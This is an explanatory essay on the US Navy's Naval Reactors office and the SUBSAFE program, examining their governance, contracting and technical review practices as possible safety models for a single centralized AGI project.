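# Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as safety models for a single AGI project

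## The two Navy programs and the proposal to copy them

Naval Reactors (NR) is a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, responsible for every nuclear reactor that powers an American warship. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, set it up in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, is a separate and narrower Navy effort. It certifies that a submarine will keep water out and can recover from flooding. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard.

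Other organizations have tried to learn from both programs. NASA began a formal exchange with the Navy's submarine engineers in 2002, and after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia the next year, an admiral from each program testified before the House Science Committee. More recently, people have asked whether artificial intelligence development should copy these programs, and in particular whether one organization should control all work on the most powerful systems, as NR controls naval reactors.

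### One command, two jobs

In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, NR's director at the time of the hearing described the office's responsibilities, which ran from research and design through procurement, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance and refueling to the disposal of worn-out plants. They also included training crews and controlling radiation. The office was then responsible for 103 reactors.

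SUBSAFE does not cover reactor safety. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, the officer with authority over its technical requirements, told the committee that other programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors, and that SUBSAFE does not "spread or dilute its focus" beyond watertight integrity and recovery from flooding (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Its rules apply within the SUBSAFE boundary, which consists of the listed structures, systems and components critical to those two purposes.

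Both programs are part of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. Naval Reactors (NR) is one of its directorates, NAVSEA 08. For SUBSAFE, the ship design directorate, NAVSEA 05, makes the final decisions on technical requirements, while NAVSEA 07Q, an office in the undersea warfare directorate, manages the program and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work. Program managers, who are responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, must satisfy both NAVSEA 05 and 07Q.

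Only NR is a single owner in the full sense of one organization with authority over, and responsibility for, a hazardous technology through its whole life. SUBSAFE divides power among offices that are independent of one another, and Sullivan says that any participant in a certification can stop it until somebody resolves the problem. The two programs therefore differ in design, though some people cite both as evidence for central control.

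### How a nuclear submarine moves and how it comes up

A naval reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. The splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms, and pumps push water through the core to carry the heat away. In a pressurized-water reactor, the type in American submarines, high pressure keeps this water liquid far above its normal boiling point. The hot water flows through tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water. The steam turns turbines that drive the propeller and generate the ship's electricity.

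A scram is the rapid shutdown of the reactor. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, go into the core and stop the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produces some heat, but too little to keep the main turbines running for long. The crew then has the battery and a small electric motor for propulsion.

A submarine that loses propulsion in deep water can sink. A submerged boat weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so taking on some water makes it heavy enough to sink. It can still drive itself upward if it has speed, but the horizontal fins that steer it up and down work only when water flows over them.

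Test depth is the greatest depth at which the Navy lets a submarine operate in peacetime, and crews take the boat there on trials to prove it can withstand the pressure. The hull would collapse at some greater depth, and the gap between the two depths is the safety margin. Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres, so at 300 metres (a round figure for illustration) the sea presses on each square centimetre of hull with roughly 30 kilograms of force. Every pipe joint open to the sea is under the same pressure, and a broken one lets water in very fast.

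The other way to surface is to blow the ballast tanks, which lie outside the pressure hull and are full of seawater while the boat is submerged. The crew releases compressed air into the tanks, which forces the water out through openings at the bottom and makes the boat light enough to rise. At 300 metres the water pressure is about 31 atmospheres, so emptying a tank takes about 31 times as much air as it would just under the surface.

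A single leak can disable both of a submarine's means of reaching the surface, propulsion and blowing the ballast tanks. In the Navy's reconstruction of Thresher's loss, as Sullivan gives it, spray from a failed joint short-circuited electrical equipment and shut the reactor down, and ice in the air pipes then restricted the air needed to empty the ballast tanks. Today SUBSAFE covers the joint and the air pipes and NR covers the reactor, but an accident can spread from one program's systems to the other's in seconds.

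### The argument for a single owner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work. In a single AGI project, one organization, public or private, would do all development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, in a country or in the world. No such project exists, and several rival firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI. In September 2026 CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that these three were discussing common safety standards, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged public fear that competition might sideline safety.

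The case for replacing those firms with something like NR can be set out in seven steps:

1. NR has authority over every American naval reactor from design to disposal, so a fault on any ship or in any factory comes to the attention of the same headquarters.
2. That headquarters sets one technical standard and can apply a correction to the whole fleet.
3. No rival builder can overtake NR while it stops to fix something.
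4. When a reactor fails, NR cannot pass the blame to anyone else, so its leaders have a strong reason to look for trouble early.
5. These four conditions explain much of NR's safety record.
6. Competing AI firms lack all four. Each sees mainly its own faults, writes its own standard, loses ground if it pauses and can point to what the others are doing.
7. A single AGI project would have all four, and would therefore correct its errors better than competing firms do.

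This chain is a reconstruction, and no one author appears to have published it whole. The point about blame is Rickover's. In the passage that Bowman read to Congress, Rickover says that responsibility can rest only in an individual, and that unless you can point to that person after a failure, "you have never had anyone really responsible." The safety record comes from official statements. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, gives over 179 million miles without a reactor accident. He is not a neutral source, since he is a former submarine officer and now heads the nuclear agency that supports NR alongside the Navy.

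In one small historical case, central control also plainly worked better than dispersed contracts. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, left the production of zirconium, a metal for cladding reactor fuel, to private bidders in 1949. A year later they still had not scaled it up. Rickover took over, had Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory make the metal under his close supervision, and invited outside bids only once the process worked. The case offers evidence about output but little about safety. It also shows that a single owner need not do everything itself, since Westinghouse was a private company throughout.

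Two of the steps look weak. NR had no American rival, but it had a Soviet one, and Yang lists among Rickover's achievements that the United States had nuclear submarines three years before the Soviet Union. A national AGI project would also have foreign competitors, and only a worldwide project would avoid them.

The other doubtful step is to credit NR's record to its ownership. Rickover warned against this kind of inference in testimony after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which Bowman quotes with approval. He said that people kept asking him for a simple trick, and that picking out one aspect of the program as the key "will not work", because every element depended on the rest. One of those elements is safety culture, the shared habits that govern how people treat a hazard when no inspector is present. In Bowman's version, safety is part of everyone's job, while other organizations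 might leave it to a separate department. A firm could have that habit despite having ten competitors, or still lack it after years as a monopoly.

It is also unclear whether any of this carries over to AI. In high-reliability engineering, which covers things like reactors and aircraft that must not fail, engineers check a product against a design specification and the specification against what the world requires. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* says that in one sense these methods obviously do not apply to AGI. An engineer can write down what a reactor valve has to do, but nobody has a comparable specification for a machine that is supposed to do anything a capable person can.

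### Who has proposed a single AGI project

The best-known official call for a national AGI program came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted the program to speed up AGI development, whereas advocates of the NR model expect consolidation to remove the pressure to hurry.

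Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already circulated the idea that June. *IV. The Project*, a chapter in his essay series, predicts that the US government will end up in charge and that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). The chapter is primarily a forecast, motivated by national security.

The same concern appears in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the longest study of how such a project might work, written by two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI. They argue that the main problem with private laboratories is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated them. They spent twelve months on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and data center builders. Unlike NR, their project would combine development with offensive operations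 to disrupt similar projects abroad. They leave open whether the government should nationalize the laboratories or contract with them, and they concede that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, may prove impossible to control. They also want a chain of command in which no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. Rickover's principle of one responsible individual would need some adjustment to meet that requirement.

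Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features to make that less dangerous. She takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise, but warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She also explains how the government might shut out rivals without formally taking over any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel firms to accept defense contracts. Using it to monopolize computing power could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else. She notes that it is contested whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts.

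Calls for public control increased in 2026. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalization would not necessarily produce a single project, since a government could own three laboratories and keep them separate. A private merger would produce a single project without nationalization. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) that Altman named a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one way the race might end. This report is second-hand, and naming a possible outcome does not mean that he recommended it.

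The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, has been compared to the Manhattan Project, but CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* describes a platform for scientific research that joins 17 national laboratories with universities and industry. Unlike a single AGI project, it leaves the firms that build frontier AI in business.

Writers on AI do mention Rickover, usually in praise of speed. In War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, asked why the Navy had no office to push AI-enabled weapons into the fleet as NR had pushed nuclear power. NR had gone from a formal requirement to a submarine under way in less than eight years. McLemore and Jimenez also wanted rigorous training and accountable military oversight, but they expected private companies to go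 on leading AI research, so their office would have been responsible only for the Navy's use of AI. In 2026 the chief executive of IP3, a company with a commercial interest in nuclear energy, called for a national "Rickover Plan" for sovereign AI, meaning AI on infrastructure that a country controls. Hermann (2026), in *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission*, summarizes the plan as long-term investment in computing, energy and semiconductors. Her title comes close to the single-owner argument, but her subject is power supply and industrial capacity. None of these writers proposes NR or SUBSAFE as the blueprint for a single AGI project, and such a proposal is hard to find anywhere.

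Opponents object for different reasons. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees calls for government control of AI as the latest in a long line of demands that the state manage or own a powerful new technology. His objection would not apply to a private merger. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* criticizes the nuclear analogy and treats it as useful mainly as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. NR's defenders consider the concentration of responsibility in one person a strength, so their disagreement with the article is not only about AI.

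Others want nuclear standards of care but see no need for one owner. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in 2026, wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" against human error. Live Science's opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* uses the civil nuclear industry as a model. After Three Mile Island, separately owned American nuclear companies jointly set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at one another's plants, because an accident at any one company harmed them all.

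## One office responsible for every naval reactor

Unlike the civil nuclear companies, the Navy had a single office responsible for all its reactors, largely because one officer, Rickover, held two jobs. After the Second World War, the Navy designed and operated ships, while the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for nuclear research and development. Bowman told Congress that Rickover realized he would need authority in both organizations. From 1948, Rickover ran a joint program and held a post in each.

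### Two posts and a patron

Rickover began with much less. The Navy sent him and a few young engineering officers to Oak Ridge, a Manhattan Project site in Tennessee, to learn what they could and report back. A submarine officer who visited them there and quietly helped Rickover from then on tells the story in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a history prepared for the Department of Energy. In 1947 the Navy's leaders feared that the Air Force would take over all nuclear weapons, so they put most of their research effort into arming aircraft carriers. A nuclear engine for submarines was a distant second priority. Rickover bypassed some of his superiors and got a supporting directive from Admiral Chester Nimitz, then chief of naval operations.

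A submarine reactor needed both the Commission's scientists and the Navy's shipbuilders, and a design dispute between the two agencies would normally have had to go up both hierarchies. Because Rickover held a post in each agency, he could settle such disputes himself. According to Navy lore, he wrote a request from one office and approved it from the other. Holding both posts also meant that a superior who wanted to stop him controlled only half of his program.

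Despite all this, in 1953, two years before the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea, the Navy's engineering officers passed Rickover over for promotion to admiral, which meant automatic retirement at 30 years' service. The Senate then withheld its usual approval from the Navy's entire promotion list. To end the deadlock, Robert Anderson, the secretary of the navy, ordered a special selection board, which promoted Rickover. The foreword to Duncan's history describes Congress as the real source of his power and says he showed its members a deference that the Navy and industry never saw. For its first three decades, NR's authority depended heavily on Rickover's standing with a few legislators.

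### Executive Order 12344

Rickover left in 1982, and on February 1 of that year President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve what Rickover had built. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one person in charge of the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. That person can be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

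The director's term is eight years, so every full term spans two presidential elections. The secretaries of energy and of the navy can end it early or extend it only if both agree. An officer who takes the job is nominated for the rank of four-star admiral. In 2003 the commander of NAVSEA was a three-star vice admiral, so the director, who headed one directorate within NAVSEA, outranked the head of the whole command.

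Besides the cradle-to-grave duties that Bowman listed for Congress, the order contains several powers that an ordinary engineering office would lack:

- The director prescribes and enforces the safety standards for naval reactors, including those that protect workers, the public and the environment.
- He directly supervises the two government laboratories that design the reactors, Bettis and Knolls.
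- His agreement is needed in choosing, training and assigning the people who operate or maintain reactors, even when they work for somebody else.
- He oversees the program's security, public information, purchasing and finances.
- He reports directly to the chief of naval operations and can go straight to either secretary.

NR both builds and regulates the Navy's reactors, while in the civil industry the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets rules for companies it does not run. The director supervises the technical side of nuclear propulsion, but the order does not put him in command of any ship or let him decide how many ships the Navy buys.

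A president could have revoked the executive order until 1984, when Congress provided that its provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012). In 1999 Congress moved the Energy Department's half of the program into the new National Nuclear Security Administration. The director became a deputy administrator there and kept all the functions he had under the order (U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*).

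The most recent change came with the annual defense policy act for 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act repealed the 1984 sentence, then among the laws on war and national defense, and put a similar one into Title 10, which covers the armed forces. The new text, in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), still keeps the order in force until Congress changes it. The change appears to be organizational, since the director's term and powers are the same as before.

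### Who pays, and for what

NR manages its own reactor programs, including their budgets and schedules. Its legal authority over contractors would be less effective if another office controlled the money. The fullest public description of this arrangement is a report that NASA (2003) produced from its exchange with the Navy. According to the report, NR's control of program management keeps budget and schedule pressure from affecting reactor safety.

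SUBSAFE separates the people responsible for cost from the people who set technical requirements, so trading one against the other involves more than one office. In Naval Reactors, both groups report to the same director, who could in principle make the trade without anyone outside noticing. Bowman says the order of work prevents this. Engineers first establish the range of technically acceptable solutions, and only then look for one that fits the budget and schedule. If they need more time or money, they ask for it. This is a good rule, but it relies on habit rather than on separate offices, and it works only while Congress is willing to pay.

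NR itself is small. In 2003 its headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, with another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. The two laboratories employed about 5,500 people. The government owned them, but a Bechtel subsidiary ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls. A third main contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, bought most of the equipment. The laboratories worked only for NR.

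The contracts with these three firms were cost-plus-fixed-fee, with no bonuses, which means the government repaid each firm's costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Suppose the fee is $5 million on work expected to cost $100 million. The firm earns $5 million whether the work costs $90 million or $110 million, and whether it finishes in March or June, so it gains nothing by skipping a test to meet a date. It also has little reason to save money, so the government has to know enough to judge whether an expense is necessary. Bowman made this point to Congress, saying that much of the technical expertise must be inside the government organization that oversees the contractors.

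The makers of key components typically worked for a fixed price, which gave them an incentive to cut costs because they kept every dollar they saved. NR dealt with that through inspection. The Defense Department's contract management agency supplied the inspectors, but NR chose each one and gave them technical direction.

There were only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, and NASA describes many of the key contractors as basically captive because the nuclear Navy bought a large part of their output. Such firms could not easily ignore the Navy's complaints. The Navy probably depended on them too, since it had so few sources of specialized parts that it could not readily drop one.

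Rickover had used the same leverage far more harshly. He controlled huge sums in contracts. The submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's history says he used them destructively as well as constructively, on individuals and on whole companies. His representatives in shipyards and factories, whom people there called "Rickover's spies," wrote him weekly reports that only he was meant to read.

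Naval Reactors is responsible for each reactor throughout its life, but its present director, Admiral William Houston, still has to ask Congress for money, and the office can lack the funds to replace the building where it examines old cores. In his *Statement of Admiral William Houston* to a Senate subcommittee, Houston (2026) said that many key buildings date from the late 1940s and that the program carries about $7 billion in environmental liabilities. He had also commissioned independent reviews of the cost of a new facility for spent fuel.

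### What it means for one person to be responsible

Rickover's rule that someone must be identifiable as responsible also applies to everyone below the director. He said that sharing or delegating a responsibility does not reduce your own portion of it. An engineer at headquarters who writes an instruction about a pump remains responsible for its safety even after a dozen colleagues have agreed to it.

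Naval Reactors (NR) has a reactor safety section, but it has no special veto and does not take over responsibility for safety from the engineers. It reviews proposals, runs the safety analyses and argues its case as an equal, and disputes go up to the director if necessary. NR's managers try to keep engineers from assuming, as they can in many organizations, that the safety department will catch their mistakes. The general manager of Knolls told his staff that outside reviews did not diminish their own responsibility.

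A rule like this would have little effect if people changed jobs every two years. According to Bowman, nearly all the headquarters staff arrived straight from college, and the section heads averaged more than 25 years in the program. A junior engineer who helped design a component could well be in charge of the same system when it was in service. Engineers who expected to stay that long had a reason to reject repairs that would last only until the next inspection.

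The procedure that NASA describes is meant to keep the doctrine from turning into a hunt for a culprit when something goes wrong. Managers quickly gather the people involved and establish what happened, with the emphasis "wholly on fact finding, not on assigning blame." For the most significant events, senior managers then usually hold a separate meeting on root causes and long-term corrections. Responsibility here means that a particular person has to fix the fault and show that the fix worked, not that whoever made the mistake must be punished.

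It is less clear that this was always the practice. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, Rickover treated anything short of zero defects as cause for dismissal, and his usual punishment was unpaid overtime until the deficiency was fixed. People who work under that threat have reason to be careful, but also to keep quiet about mistakes. The gentler description comes from a 2003 report that a senior NR official signed to confirm its accuracy, so it is better evidence of the policy than of what a nervous sailor would do.

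### The outside checks

An office that writes and enforces its own safety rules needs outsiders to review both the rules and their enforcement. For naval reactors, the main outside reviewers are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Both review the safety analysis of each new plant design, and the Commission's staff compare particular aspects with the best commercial plants. NASA found no other external, independent assessment of naval reactor safety.

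These reviews come at the design stage, and new designs are now rare. Houston says the reactor plant for the Columbia class, the Navy's next ballistic missile submarine, has taken more than two decades to develop. For the rest of a reactor's life, the director is responsible for the standards and their enforcement.

NR also learns from equipment failures in the civil industry. Its contractors receive the Commission's bulletins about faulty pumps, circuit breakers and other parts in commercial plants. If a naval plant uses the same part, they fix the problem or replace the part. In 2003 there were 103 naval reactors and 103 commercial ones in the United States, so NR could learn from an equal number of reactors that other people owned and ran. A single AGI project with no competitors would have no comparable outside systems to learn from, at least within the territory it covered.

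Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, spent 14 months in the early 1990s reviewing environmental, health and safety practices at NR's laboratories and other sites. They had free access to people, facilities and records. They examined 919 formal audits of the laboratories by NR's field offices over three years, and 199 reports of radiological deficiencies from one laboratory in a single month. Virtually all the problems were minor, as were the reactor events the auditors sampled. They told a House panel that they had found "no significant deficiencies," and took the large numbers of audits and reports as a sign of thorough inspection.

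That is the strongest independent evidence in NR's favor, and it is reasonable to give it weight. But it is more than 30 years old, and it covered sites on land, not the reactors on ships at sea. State and federal environmental regulators can also audit NR, but only in areas the law has not assigned to NR itself.

Congress is the most powerful check because it can change the law and withhold funding. Directors testify regularly, and committees sometimes request reports as well. In 2026 one committee wanted the navy secretary and the director to report by March 1, 2027, on how the Navy could build a planned class of battleships without disrupting nuclear shipbuilding, according to TWZ's *Legislators Demand Navy Prove Trump Class Battleships Won't Sink U.S. Nuclear Shipbuilding*. That request concerns industrial capacity, and Houston's 2026 statement is mostly about budgets and construction.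 Legislators who want to know whether a technical standard, such as one for valves, is strict enough must rely largely on the office that wrote it.

Most of NR's technical requirements are classified, and so are the safety analyses that the Commission reads. An independent engineer therefore cannot compare the requirements with the results and publish a disagreement, as one could for a civil power station. Houston told the Senate that regulatory oversight of the program was "tightly focused and transparent," but it may be transparent only to the few people with clearances.

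### Did it all depend on Rickover?

Even admirers describe Rickover as a bully. Williams, who calls him a personal hero, concedes that he was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry." The officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's history, a self-described devotee, lists Rickover's tools as "personal dominance, power, invective, and fear." He also writes that Rickover had decided never to retire, got rid of each potential successor as soon as one emerged, and took no account of his own failing powers.

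The same officer says Rickover was careful about safety because he had so many enemies that even a small accident would have given them an excuse to remove him. He therefore had completed work ripped out on suspicion of a defect. If this is right, some of the pressure for safety came from hostile people outside the program, which complicates the single-owner argument. Putting a technology under one owner does not supply such opponents, and a popular director might have been more willing to accept a marginal weld.

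By the end of Rickover's tenure, the risks of the arrangement were hard to ignore. In July 1981, aged 81, he was in charge during a sea trial of the new submarine USS La Jolla. In a test that switches the engines from full ahead to full astern, the boat went out of control for a time and sank deeper than intended. The best-known account is not neutral, since it comes from John Lehman, the navy secretary who was already trying to replace Rickover. Whatever the details, the arrangement has a structural problem, because the director supervises these trials in person and a captain is badly placed to overrule a four-star admiral who has a say in his next assignment. Lehman forced Rickover out a few months later.

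After Rickover retired, a Navy inquiry found that he had accepted gifts over many years from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat yard built submarines under his supervision. Navy Secretary Lehman censured him in 1985. Rickover said that the gifts had never influenced a decision, and no one has shown that they compromised a reactor. Still, the foreword to Duncan's history, published five years after the censure, states that Rickover allowed himself no financial excess "of any kind." When one official has such power over a supplier's business, an outsider should probably review his financial dealings with the supplier as well as the technical work.

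Critics also accuse Rickover of steering the whole nuclear industry toward water cooling before the alternatives had had a fair trial. He chose pressurized water for most of the fleet, and his office then built the civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, on the same principle. But the Navy did try an alternative. USS Seawolf, the second American nuclear submarine, went to sea in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Sodium carries heat well without high pressure, but it reacts violently with water, and the plant had leaks. The Navy soon replaced the sodium reactor with a pressurized-water one.

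Seawolf is a good answer for submarines, because Rickover built the rival sodium-cooled design and gave it up after trying it. It is a weaker answer for power stations on land, which have plenty of space and no ocean around the sodium. With only one owner, a technology that fails its first test in one setting may not get another chance elsewhere.

The best defence of NR is that it has outlasted its founder by more than four decades. Bowman, the third director after Rickover, said in 2003 that its organization, responsibilities and core values had remained largely unchanged. Defense Daily's *Houston Takes Over Top Post at Naval Nuclear Propulsion* reported that Houston took over from Admiral Frank Caldwell in January 2024, at a ceremony attended by the energy and navy secretaries. The office had kept operating while the handover was delayed. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To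 Lead Naval Reactors* explains that one senator was blocking all military promotions over a Pentagon travel policy unrelated to reactors.

This is decent evidence that NR no longer needs Rickover, but not that it can do without an unusually capable director. Houston still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, and in 2025 he led the sea trials of two new submarines. As of 2003, the director had to personally authorize the first startup of every new naval reactor. The 1982 order made Rickover's habits part of the director's job, and a bad director could stay for eight years unless the secretaries of energy and of the navy agreed to remove him.

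## How technical decisions are made and disputed inside Naval Reactors

The director has final authority over technical questions, but most of them start with a letter from an engineer three levels below him. NR does all its official business by letter. Staff can exchange information by telephone if somebody then writes it down, and in 2003 nobody could take official action by email. A proposal to change even one part of a reactor goes through a series of written steps, most of which give somebody a chance to object.

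### Changing one valve

NASA describes these steps in general terms. Suppose engineers at the Bettis laboratory want to change the metal on the sealing surface of a valve in the reactor's cooling system because the current metal wears out too soon.

Bettis writes a recommendation, and its specialists in every related discipline review it. The laboratory may not ask headquarters beforehand whether it would agree, because NR wants each laboratory to remain responsible for its own technical judgment. If one Bettis metallurgist thinks the new metal will crack, the recommendation has to record her objection and explain why the laboratory did not accept it. If the objection involves reactor safety, somebody must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. Copies go to the other laboratory, Knolls, and to headquarters.

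At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the valve asks other sections for comments and often goes back to the laboratory with questions. He decides whether to approve the change, approve it with comments or refuse it, and writes a reply, which should be his best effort and not a rough draft. He circulates the reply for concurrence, the documented agreement of each technical section that the change affects. Staff call this "tissuing" the letter.

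He lists the people who must concur and, separately, those who only receive a copy. The materials section would probably check the valve's new metal for corrosion. The chemistry section would ask about the particles that wear off, because they can become radioactive as the water carries them through the core. Duncan records that this happened at the Shippingport power station, where corrosion particles settled in parts of the cooling system and raised radiation levels. If crews would have to operate the valve very differently, a section that includes fleet operators on shore duty must also concur. Anyone who receives a copy can tell the author that he has left a section off the lists.

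Before concurring, an engineer must be satisfied that the change is sound in his own discipline and that the action as a whole is suitable, so a chemist should not sign merely because the chemistry is fine. If two engineers cannot agree, their section heads may step in. If that fails, whoever still objects writes a dissent, which the director considers with the proposal before either asking for more review or deciding. If a letter changes substantially after some people have agreed to it, its author must go back to all of them or circulate it again.

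By then the director has already had a chance to read the letter, because he gets a pink copy when the author first circulates it. If he questions anything, he can put the letter on hold, and it cannot go out until the author, usually with his section head, has cleared it with the director. According to Bowman, Rickover began this practice in July 1949. Duncan explains that under Rickover, no section chief or project manager could intercept or alter a pink copy. Young engineers drafted most of the letters, so Rickover could see their reasoning before their bosses had revised it.

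The reply then goes to Bettis. Headquarters may have ordered something quite different from what the laboratory proposed, and NR expects Bettis to object if it thinks the order is technically wrong. Urgent equipment problems can follow a shorter route that still requires a written record and all the necessary reviews.

This paperwork gives later engineers a record of why their predecessors made a decision. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover called it invaluable to be able to look up the basis for an action years later. NR also encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents that give the reasons for technical decisions. These documents address one of Rickover's regular complaints, that young engineers proposed changes to specifications without understanding why they had been written.

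### Overlapping sections

In 2003 headquarters had four levels: the director, section heads, group heads and responsible engineers. It had about 300 engineers in 25 sections, an average of roughly a dozen each.

NR gives its sections overlapping responsibilities so that people in different positions look at the same problem. Some sections handle a type of component, such as valves, and others a whole system or a subject such as materials. Project officers follow a class of ship or a group of sites. A faulty valve would concern the valve section, a fluid systems section, the project officer for the ship and possibly others. In Duncan's account of the Rickover years, the technical engineer would want to know why the part had failed and which other ships had it, the project officer would worry about the schedule, and somebody from the fiscal section would look at the cost. Usually they agreed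 on a course of action and presented Rickover with the alternatives.

Most large engineering projects have systems engineers, who make sure the parts work together, but NR had no such post in 2003. Each section was responsible for its own connections with the others, and the laboratories did much of the integration. However, NASA noticed that the head of the fluid systems section responsible for a design had in practice become that design's systems engineer.

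Rickover liked to say that he had no organization, meaning that he would move engineers wherever the work needed them. His official chart was a single box containing his own post, and in 1980 he issued an elaborate one with all the boxes labeled in Chinese. His headquarters had 359 people that year and about 380 in 2003, although the number of reactors had by then fallen to 103, from 152 in 1979.

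### Two laboratories

NR keeps two laboratories to design its reactors, Bettis and Knolls, though using one would presumably cost less. Headquarters writes the main requirements for a new reactor and sends them to both, then chooses one to lead the design. The other reviews the work as it proceeds and leads work on some components. Each may suggest ideas for the other's parts, and headquarters approves the final combination.

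The second laboratory matters because headquarters does not normally check the laboratories' calculations in depth. When it wants an in-depth check, it can give one laboratory's documents to the other to review.

The best-documented example comes from Rickover's civilian work. In the 1960s and 1970s NR developed a breeder core, which makes at least as much fuel as it uses, for the Shippingport reactor. Bettis led the project, while Knolls gave advice, checked calculations and ran experiments. The fuel was uranium-233, which a reactor can make from thorium. The fuel must release more than two neutrons for each one it absorbs, because one has to keep the chain reaction going, another has to turn a thorium atom into new fuel, and some always escape or go to waste.

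For part of the energy range, the expected yield was 2.07 neutrons, which left almost no margin. The two laboratories' experiments and calculations gave a better figure of 2.13, and after they allowed for extra neutrons from the thorium, the overall yield came to 2.26, so breeding again looked possible. When operators started the reactor in August 1977, the chain reaction began with the movable fuel 0.55 inch above the calculated position, which Duncan calls amazingly close. This is good evidence of the laboratories' competence, but we can't tell from it how many of Bettis's errors Knolls caught.

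The arrangement shows that a single owner can pay for some of the checking it might otherwise get from a competitor. But Bettis and Knolls answered to the same director, so they were not competitors in the usual sense and could easily have shared a mistaken assumption that came from headquarters.

### How many people report to the director

Published counts of the director's direct reports range from 19 to about 50, mainly because they include different groups of people. Duncan counts 13 technical engineers and 6 project engineers under Rickover, all at headquarters. For 2003, NASA counts 25 at headquarters and about 40 in total, including those from the field offices and prime contractors. Bowman's figure of about 50 covers his section heads and NR's representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major vendors. He did not itemize them, so the difference of about ten between his figure and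 NASA's cannot be explained exactly.

The lowest count, 19, leaves out 39 people at contractors and field sites who had the same access to Rickover and telephoned him on fixed days of the week. Including them brings the total to 58, and their scheduled calls alone came to 90 a week. Rickover ridiculed the management theory of the time that nobody could directly supervise more than five or six people whose work overlapped.

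A field representative had to call Rickover even when he had nothing to report. Rickover might slam down the receiver without a word, but the office had a record of the call. The representative's assistants also wrote reports, which went to Rickover with the representative's weekly letter. The representative saw each report only after its author had signed it, and he could not change a word. He could cross out a paragraph he considered minor, but Rickover still had to be able to read it.

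By 2003 the heads of field offices, their technical assistants and the general managers of the prime contractors wrote to the director every two weeks. Many of the managers one level below the general managers wrote every four weeks. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months, or monthly while their ships were in maintenance. The heads of the field offices and contractors also spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. Anyone writing from a field office or contractor also had to discuss the subject with the responsible people at headquarters, so the letters were not simply a way to complain about colleagues in secret.

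These reports make it harder for a section head to keep bad news from the director, but they also give the director a great deal to read. A secretary brought Rickover a new stack of mail every few hours. When he returned from a sea trial, a messenger was waiting at the dock with a briefcase of documents, and he sometimes worked on his mail in the hospital hours after an operation. With the same reporting system, a director who read less carefully would probably catch fewer errors.

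### Safety without a veto

Bowman uses the word "mainstreamed" for making safety part of everyone's work. He told Congress that, as chief of naval personnel, he had startled an audience at the military's equal opportunity institute by announcing plans to put them out of their jobs. His reason was that a good organization should not need specialists to remind managers to do what is right.

NR has nevertheless kept its reactor safety section. Bowman said that its staff deal with outside bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, maintain the computer models used for safety analysis, and remember past problems. They also check independently whether everyone else is getting used to a danger.

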